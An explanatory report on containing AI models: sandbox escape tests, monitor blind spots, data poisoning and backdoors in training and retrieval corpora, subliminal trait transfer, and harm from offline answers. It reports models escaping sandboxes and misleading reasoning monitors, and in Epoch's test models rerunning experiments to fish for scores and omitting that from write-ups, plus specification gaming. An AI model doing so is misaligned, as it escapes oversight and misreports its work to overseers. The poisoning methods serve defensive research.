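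The main published evidence that the boundary holds comes from OpenAI's own tests. The company had teams of its strongest models, including a forthcoming hacking model called GPT-6 Astra Cyber, try to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The models processed hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments) during the tests. They found flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines used as sandboxes, new paths to the internet and covert channels between machines. OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the affected open-source software and added monitoring for hidden signals.

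OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no easy way to escape without its monitors noticing. It expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The exercise is better evidence than a review of settings, because the attackers were about as capable as the models the boundary has to contain. But OpenAI designed the boundary, ran the tests and judged the results. Its conclusion also depends on the monitors noticing an escape in time, and developers and testers took very different lengths of time to notice the earlier incidents.

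| Incident | Earliest known crossing | When staff recognised it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's cyber range | 25 July or soon after | 28 July | Monitoring of data transfers |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | January | 24 July for three incidents, later for the January one | A review of old records |
| OpenAI's package service | 26 May | In part in late May, in full on 20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials |

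Monitoring has improved since then. When Anthropic tested its new tools on the Irregular incidents, the monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had repeatedly described its environment as simulated and they relied on that description.

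On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxing as one of several safeguards, alongside alignment, monitoring and controls that block dangerous actions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report from a Japanese news site, adds that training work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem, and in the July case almost eight weeks passed between the agents' first internet access and OpenAI's full discovery of what they were doing.

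The new arrangement had also been in use for only about nine weeks by early December, even counting from 1 October, when OpenAI resumed its most advanced training. By comparison, the first break-in from Irregular's misconfigured environment went unnoticed for more than six months.

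## Poisoned documents in a frozen corpus

OpenAI's offline copy of the web keeps models in training away from live websites, but the models still read whatever the copy contains. Data poisoning means planting material in a corpus to change how a model that trains on it or reads it behaves. The attacker plants the material before the web is copied, so disconnecting the model afterwards doesn't remove it.

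Freezing can even make planted text last longer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that volunteers undo about half of the malicious edits to English Wikipedia within five minutes and about 90% within a day. If someone copies a page before a volunteer undoes the edit, the copy keeps the edit permanently. Training a model on that copy can then affect the model's weights, where nobody can find and delete the edit's effect as they could delete text from a document.

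Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, so ordinary tests can miss it. Other poisoning teaches a model something false, or misleads a model that finds the planted text in a search.

### Changed pages and well-timed edits

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, without the pictures. Storing the pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems, so each user downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years after the list came out. By then, a site's domain registration may have lapsed and the domain may have a new owner, who decides which picture users receive with the old caption.

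Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Such small shares can be enough for an attack to work. The researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

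The remedy is to check each picture against a hash, the kind of fingerprint staff use to check files entering an air-gapped network. The publisher computes the hash when listing the picture, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, and six of the datasets now include hashes. But the check also rejects pictures that a site has only resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would therefore have discarded about 62% of the images still online, although the researchers had found no attack on that dataset.

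A complete stored copy avoids this loss. Every user gets the same 3.3 million files, and the hashes show whether anyone has changed them since the copy was made. In this respect, a verified snapshot is safer than downloading from live sites. However, a file that was already poisoned when it was copied will still match its hash.

An attacker who can predict when a page will be copied can time a malicious edit so that the copy includes it. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site but publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on a regular schedule. Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders could predict roughly when the process would reach a given article and edit it shortly before. They estimated that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in 6.5% of the articles in a copy of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median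 of 8.2%.

These figures are based on past editing records, and no edits were made to test them. The calculation leaves out the editing limits and bans that a real attacker would run into, so the achievable share is probably much lower. It also assumes only one attempt per article, which lowers the estimate.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or it could hold each copy back and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Giving moderators a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits they catch from 50% to 90%, so only a fifth as many would survive. A hospital that copies medical articles on the first of every month could likewise vary the date and wait before releasing the copy to its model. Neither measure helps against a false statement that no reviewer notices.

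### The number of documents and the share of the corpus

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern language model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would control roughly 0.004% of that corpus. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

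Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, but the researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at every model size. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, a nearly harmless behaviour that the team could measure without further training.

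With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. With 100, it did not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training text is easy to calculate:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to reach a 0.0035% share | 250 | About 5,400 |

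The same 250 documents were enough for the larger model, although their share of the training data was about 22 times smaller than in the smaller model. If success had depended on that share, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents. Adding clean text therefore didn't weaken the attack, and a developer who collects more of the web gives attackers more places to put poisoned documents.

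If poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, the developer also has to consider how many get past a filter, which a high detection rate can obscure. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that removes 95% of them leaves 500, twice as many as the experiment needed. The filter would have to remove 99% to leave only 100, the number that failed in the experiment.

The team got similar results when it fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In that test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference for the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

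*SilentCall* (2026) confirmed the pattern for a model that uses tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. This threshold is higher than 250, so the number of examples an attack needs evidently depends on the behaviour and the stage of training.

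*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to this rule. It used fine-tuning data to give models a fondness for a particular politician, country or religion, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Success therefore depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. This may be because clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so don't weaken the backdoor, whereas the rest of the data can weaken a general preference. If so, adding clean text protects against some kinds of poisoning but not against backdoors.

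### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

After a model's basic training, or pretraining, developers train it further before release on example conversations, people's preferences and often practical tasks. They check this data more carefully than the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive this later training. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

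Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command. By that measure, it worked on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion.

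Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

The 93% figure comes from an experiment with about 500,000 poisoned documents, so it does not show that a few hundred can take over an agent. A different kind of trigger in that experiment worked on only about 10% of prompts. With this weaker trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run. Even that rate could matter for an agent that handles thousands of tasks a day, because it could encounter a trigger often.

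Planted opinions seem to fade more easily. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one of two aircraft makers or one of two vaccine makers. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on clean conversations shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Larger model size therefore helped the defender in this experiment, although it helped the attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

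The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. A reasonable guess is that ordinary conversations involve a model's opinions and gradually correct them, while a backdoor remains unchanged because its trigger never comes up. Neither team could afford to train models anywhere near the size of today's leading ones, so it is uncertain which trend continues in larger models.

Planted misinformation can do harm without a trigger, particularly in medicine. Alber and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on planted medical misinformation became more likely to give harmful medical answers, and that standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the change. A poisoned medical model could also spread widely. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, clinical researchers often start from models that others have trained and shared. The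 hospital with the disconnected server could check every article in its own collection and still install a model trained on someone else's poisoned corpus.

### Collections that a model searches

That hospital's model also searches its collection while it works. In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the documents that best match a question and adds them to the text the model reads. An attacker who plants a document in the collection can influence answers even if the model was never trained on it. The document may contain hidden instructions, as a hostile web page can, but a plausible false statement is enough.

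*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that planting five texts per question in a database of millions made a system give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The planted share of the database is a poor measure of the risk, because the search retrieves only the few documents that match the question and a planted text competes only with those. None of the defences tested in the paper was sufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that use a single planted text per question and work better than earlier methods.

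In these attacks, each planted text affects only the question it targets and close variants. At five texts per question, corrupting the answers to 1,000 medical questions would take 5,000 planted texts. The attacker must also guess what people will ask and get the texts into the collection. Getting them in is much harder if the hospital takes articles only from a few journals than if it copies large parts of the web.

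Freezing the collection also helps the defender more here than in training. As with a stored web page, the attacker cannot revise a planted document, and staff who find it can delete it. Removing a document's influence from trained weights may require retraining the model from scratch. But a frozen collection also keeps articles that their publishers have since corrected or withdrawn, unless staff check for notices of these changes.

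*RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoned documents in the model's internal activity while it answers. This has the advantage of not depending on recognising the false text, but the operator needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A person could read every document in a corpus and still miss some poison. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. This matters for frozen corpora because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote.

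In the original experiments, the trait passed only between models that came from the same base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The theory is that the teacher is the base model with slightly shifted weights, and the shift affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate those numbers tends to shift in the same direction, so it also picks up the preference for owls. A student with different starting weights need not shift the same way when it learns from the same numbers.

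*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises later work suggesting that most of the signal carrying the trait sits at a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Removing those positions from training mostly stops the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling or paraphrasing the data also destroys the signal, and argues that the transfer requires shared starting weights.

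*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that they are not strictly necessary. The team trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models biased towards one animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students that showed a stronger preference for the animal than every control, and the typical increase among those students.

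| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the chance of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

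Using a teacher from a different base model therefore removes most of the effect but doesn't guarantee safety. In rare cases the increase was large, up to 61 points, even between models with different starting weights and data order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues tried a great many training settings, so the two results are compatible if transfer between different models is weak and appears only under some settings.

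Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on details of LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The channel looks real but too unreliable to be a good tool for an attacker, and the same unreliability makes it difficult for a defender to test for.

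A model trained on another model's number sequences can acquire more than a preference for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student, built from the same model, on number sequences the teacher wrote. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so it had partly acquired the backdoor from data that contained neither names nor French. In another test, students learned from numbers written by a teacher that cheated at chess. These students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

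*Phantom Transfer* is the most serious result for anyone who relies on filtering. Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary questions and short answers, and the planted preference passed between model families, for instance from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It also survived all 11 defences they applied to the data. In one defence, a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked looked for suspicious examples and flagged less than 6% of them. After another, in which a model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in 44% of the relevant tests, compared with 64% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data.

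Paraphrasing destroys the signal in number sequences, so *Phantom Transfer* probably works differently. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models share associations between subtle wording and particular people or places, which a paraphrase may preserve. The main experiments favored the attacker because every training example came from the poisoned teacher. An attacker who could contribute only a small share of a dataset would have much less effect, because this attack depends on the proportion of poisoned examples.

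### What curation and testing catch

The most direct defence is to collect text only from sources that an attacker cannot write to. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, recommends cryptographic signatures and records of where each dataset and model came from. A signature shows who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. For text written by a model, the record should also name that model, because subliminal learning is much more likely when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share a base model. But trusted sources alone could not supply the hundreds of billions of tokens that pretraining requires, and the review describes poisoning at that scale as an open problem.

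Developers therefore filter what they collect. Graf and colleagues measured how well this works against text that visitors add to other people's web pages. They inserted such text into stored copies of real pages and ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3. About 72% of the planted passages survived text extraction. Of those, only 5.5% survived the later filters for length, repetition, language and quality. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

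The process removed about 96% of the planted passages without recognising them as planted. Harmless text from ordinary visitors survived the later filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters discard most of the web, and planted text that reads well is about as likely to survive as anything else. Allowing for the small share of pages that accept visitors' text, the team estimated that planted text could end up in 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and leading developers may use better ones.

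Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the same study, rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims, as one would expect when the aim is to keep the meaning. Graf and colleagues propose two more specific measures: treating text written by visitors separately from a page's main text, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to find recent additions. The comparison requires old snapshots, so an operator who reads only live pages cannot make it.

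Filters that look for particular attacks work well against conspicuous ones. The filters that failed against *Phantom Transfer* caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, where an odd word made the examples easy to spot. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor worked better when the planted documents looked like ordinary prose, which is harder to detect, than when they imitated conversations with an AI model.

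Testing the finished model can reveal some of what the filters miss. Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly about their preferences and had a second model judge whether something was wrong. It flagged a problem in every test of a model with an ordinary planted preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning was much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a trigger.

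Triggers are hard to find by testing, mainly because they can be so rare. If a trigger occurs in one of every million possible test prompts, 100,000 random prompts have only about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Examining the weights avoids this search. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that uses the change in a model's weights to identify a trait it picked up in fine-tuning, without access to the training data. The method needs the model from before fine-tuning for comparison, so it cannot help if the poison was already in the pretraining corpus.

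Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control an agent's actions by checking its commands before they run and giving it few permissions. Cutting the network connection would also have blocked their attack, since the planted command had to download a program from the attacker's server. But cutting the connection would not stop a backdoor that deletes local files or changes a recommended dose.

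## What a model can do with no connection at all

A model cut off from every network keeps the abilities it learned in training. A disconnected model in a hospital can't look up yesterday's drug recall, but it can still interpret symptoms, write programs and argue a case. People still read its answers and act on them, so it can do some kinds of harm without a connection.

### What tools add to an exam score

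One way to measure how much a model depends on its connection is to give it the same exam with and without tools. Anthropic has published both scores for some of its models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the exam because leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

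| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |

By Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5 scored 91% as high without tools as with them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% with tools for the company's newest public model, but no score without them. If tools helped Fable 5.2 about as much as they helped the two earlier models, it would score between 66% and 69% without them. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 65.6% with tools. By this estimate, disconnecting Fable 5.2 would lower its score on this exam roughly as much as going back one release, or about ten weeks of progress, though the true difference could be larger or smaller.

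Training has raised closed-book scores by much more than tools add. The best model in the exam's original paper, from early 2025, scored 8%. Less than a year and a half later, Mythos 5 scored 51 points higher without tools, and tools added only another 5.5 points. Scores can also rise abruptly. On Chartography, a chart-reading test that allows no tools, Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%.

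The difference between the two scores is a net figure. Tools can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but a misleading web page can also do the reverse, so

score with tools − score without = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

A difference of 5.5 points could mean that tools corrected 6% of the answers and made 0.5% wrong, or that they corrected 15% and made 9.5% wrong. The narrowing from 7.9 points to 5.5 may also be partly due to chance, because with 2,500 questions the standard error of each score is about one percentage point.

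The difference also reflects more than internet access. The summary page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists web search, page fetching and code execution among the tools in the Mythos Preview test. The model could also condense its working text every 50,000 tokens and continue, up to 3 million tokens in total. Only search and fetching need the internet, so the hospital could let its model run calculations and work for longer on a disconnected server.

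Separating these effects requires a third run, with code but no search. Suppose a model scores 57% with no tools, 61% with code alone and 65% with code and search. Comparing the first and last scores would suggest that the connection adds 8 points, but removing it would lower the score by only 4.

How much search helps also depends on the exam. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes the questions as "Google-proof", meaning they are designed to test understanding more than retrieval, so search adds little. Search matters far more for BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp working as a single agent. A doctor's question about a guideline published last week is closer to the questions in BrowseComp.

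Leaked answers can distort either score. With search, a model might find a page that discusses the exam's questions, so Anthropic blocked known pages like this in the Mythos Preview test. Another model reviewed the transcripts, and answers confirmed to come from such pages counted as wrong. If the model already read these pages in training, blocking them during the test doesn't help, and its closed-book score would be too high.

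### Facts that no document states

Without a connection, a model can still produce facts that its training text never states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine evidence scattered across separate training examples. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model further on distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which appeared only as a code number. Each example gave one distance, which places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle, and several distances together determine where it is. When asked which city the number stood for, the model could answer that it was Paris, although none of these examples named Paris and the question included none of the distances.

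In other experiments, models saw only individual coin flips and could tell whether the coin was biased, or saw only pairs of inputs and outputs and could write down the function that connected them. The models were unreliable, particularly when they were smaller or the patterns were more complex. But the experiments showed that removing a statement from a corpus may not stop a model from reconstructing it, which also matters for developers who leave dangerous topics out of training.

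Later work found that models make similar inferences about how they should behave. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 90 biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler, such as a love of Wagner's music. The model adopted his persona, although each detail was harmless and none identified him by itself. A reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

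There is also evidence that models struggle to combine facts they learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. They reported that models did no better than chance when they had to link the two facts immediately, but succeeded when they could write out the steps. Today's leading models routinely write out long reasoning before they answer, so this limit offers less protection than it did. An operator can't restore it by disconnecting the network, because the model doesn't need a connection to reason.

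### Skill gained by practice

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, but reinforcement learning adds skill through practice. A model might try to repair a program, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Training then makes the choices that led to success more likely. All of this can happen on disconnected machines. The resulting skill is stored in the weights, so the model needs no connection to use it.

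In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how much a model can improve through practice, without new text to learn from. It trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In a 2025 paper, Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models, given many attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On this interpretation, reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find the right approach in fewer attempts.

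Even if Yue and colleagues are right, dependability matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose one uncorrected mistake ruins a 50-step task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it completes about 61%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing a task to usually completing it, even if it has learned no new facts.

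Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to carry out loosely defined engineering work for days and to coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. The model scored 89.3% on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. A model could do the same kind of work in a sandbox without a network, on whatever files and software the sandbox contained. The same persistence helped models find ways out of the test environments that failed in 2026.

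Models can also produce results that nobody could have looked up. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, solved two open problems in black hole physics before release. Search may have helped the model find earlier work, but it could not have supplied the solutions.

### An attempt to reinvent a training method

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery of this kind in their own field (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, blocked internet access and asked for a new technique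 that would beat a strong existing one.

Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time. On a more generous reading, the figure is 35%, but that doesn't account for how much slower Sol's method made training. Sol seems to have made this improvement by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they made little progress, they reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns.

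Epoch's further tests suggest that isolation was only part of what held the models back. A connected model could have found the SDPO paper in a search, but the models evidently had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it. Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and it also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that seemed to remember the paper from training. None of the three matched the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

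GPT-6 Astra still achieved the highest score, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Astra did not need to look up the method because its training data was recent enough to include it. Cutting the connection therefore withholds a published idea only until somebody installs a model trained after the idea came out.

Epoch's and Treutlein's results are compatible. The model that identified Paris had enough evidence in its training examples to determine the answer. Sol's training didn't determine that SDPO would work, so Sol had to propose methods, test them and judge which results were real. Models, at least those from the summer of 2026, seem to be weaker at that kind of judgement than at inferring an answer from their training examples.

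Models do better when the goal is a single number they can check. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports an attempt to beat the human speed record for training a small image-recognition model. Fable cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828 with a technique the record holders had not used, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement. Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, and people had to regrade much of its work.

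In an evaluation for Anthropic, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. METR relied mainly on a similar speed contest, this time for training a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's text, and METR approved the final version.

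A model that can't do research alone can still speed up people who do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Epoch's experiment had no human researcher to discard bad ideas, so it probably understates what a disconnected model could contribute to a team.

### Hacking and biology scores

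The model versions with the fewest restrictions score highest on hacking and biology. All the figures below are Anthropic's. The Opus 5.5 scores are from tests without its usual safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (hacking scenarios) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| De novo binder design (designing proteins, 24 hours) | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

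These tests involve working with software, so the scores don't measure what a model can do from memory alone. But that software can run inside a sandbox, so a disconnected model with the right programs might do nearly as well. In the flaw-finding test, a model may remember published flaws from its training text. That would make the score a worse measure of skill at finding unknown flaws, although the model would still have that knowledge when disconnected.

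Developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive hacking capabilities.

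Anthropic also had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects. Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

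The teams had tools, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the saving came from the model's weights. Losing search would hurt literature review most, unless the operator supplied the relevant papers. The weaknesses Anthropic describes are failures of judgement, which a network connection would not obviously fix.

### Harm that leaves in an answer

A model's answers have to cross the containment boundary, and the probability of harm by this path is again a product:

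P(harm) = P(answer is harmful) × P(answer gets past review) × P(someone acts on it)

Freezing the data changes only the first factor, and may raise or lower it, because the model no longer reads new hostile pages but its information goes out of date. Someone who wants help with a crime can ask a disconnected model as easily as a connected one, and freezing the corpus makes no difference if the answer draws on knowledge in the weights. The fraction of this path's risk that remains is therefore close to 1.

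A model with no connection can still cause harm if a person acts on its bad advice. For example, a hospital pharmacist might dispense a wrong dose that the model recommended. The pharmacist may know more about the patient than the model does and catch the mistake, so the chance of harm can be small. It is higher when the person is hurried or inexperienced, or has stopped checking after hundreds of good answers.

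A model's code can have effects more directly than its other answers, because a program written offline may later run on a connected machine. Suppose a hospital has a model write a program for sorting patient appointments, then installs it on a machine that can send e-mail. If the program has a serious flaw, an outsider may be able to use it to reach the appointment records. The hospital therefore needs to contain the program as well as the model, by limiting which files and networks the program can reach.

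A model with no network connection can still persuade the people who read its output. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are important evidence because people gave up money, which they don't have to do when they change an opinion on a questionnaire.

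In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. In their experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

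This is fairly good news for an operator who reviews answers, because the more effective method was also easier to notice. But the experiment covered only one kind of political opinion. Neither study tested whether a model could persuade the staff who guard it to copy a file or open a connection, the danger early writers on containment had in mind. Those staff might be harder to persuade because they expect manipulation. But the model would need to persuade only one of them once, and they might talk to it every day for years.

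Disconnecting a model makes it harder to run a persuasion campaign aimed at the public, which needs accounts and a way to post, but the model can still write the material for a person to publish. Anthropic tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

### What reviewing the answers can do

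The most common form of review is a classifier, a smaller program that checks requests and answers for danger. As with Fable 5.1, when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.2, it usually goes to a less capable model: Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. This limits how much dangerous help users can get, while those flagged by mistake can still get an answer.

Most flagged requests are harmless because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 dangerous requests and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 400 would be dangerous. No operator could have experts read all the flagged requests, and refusing them automatically would annoy the users who sent the harmless ones.

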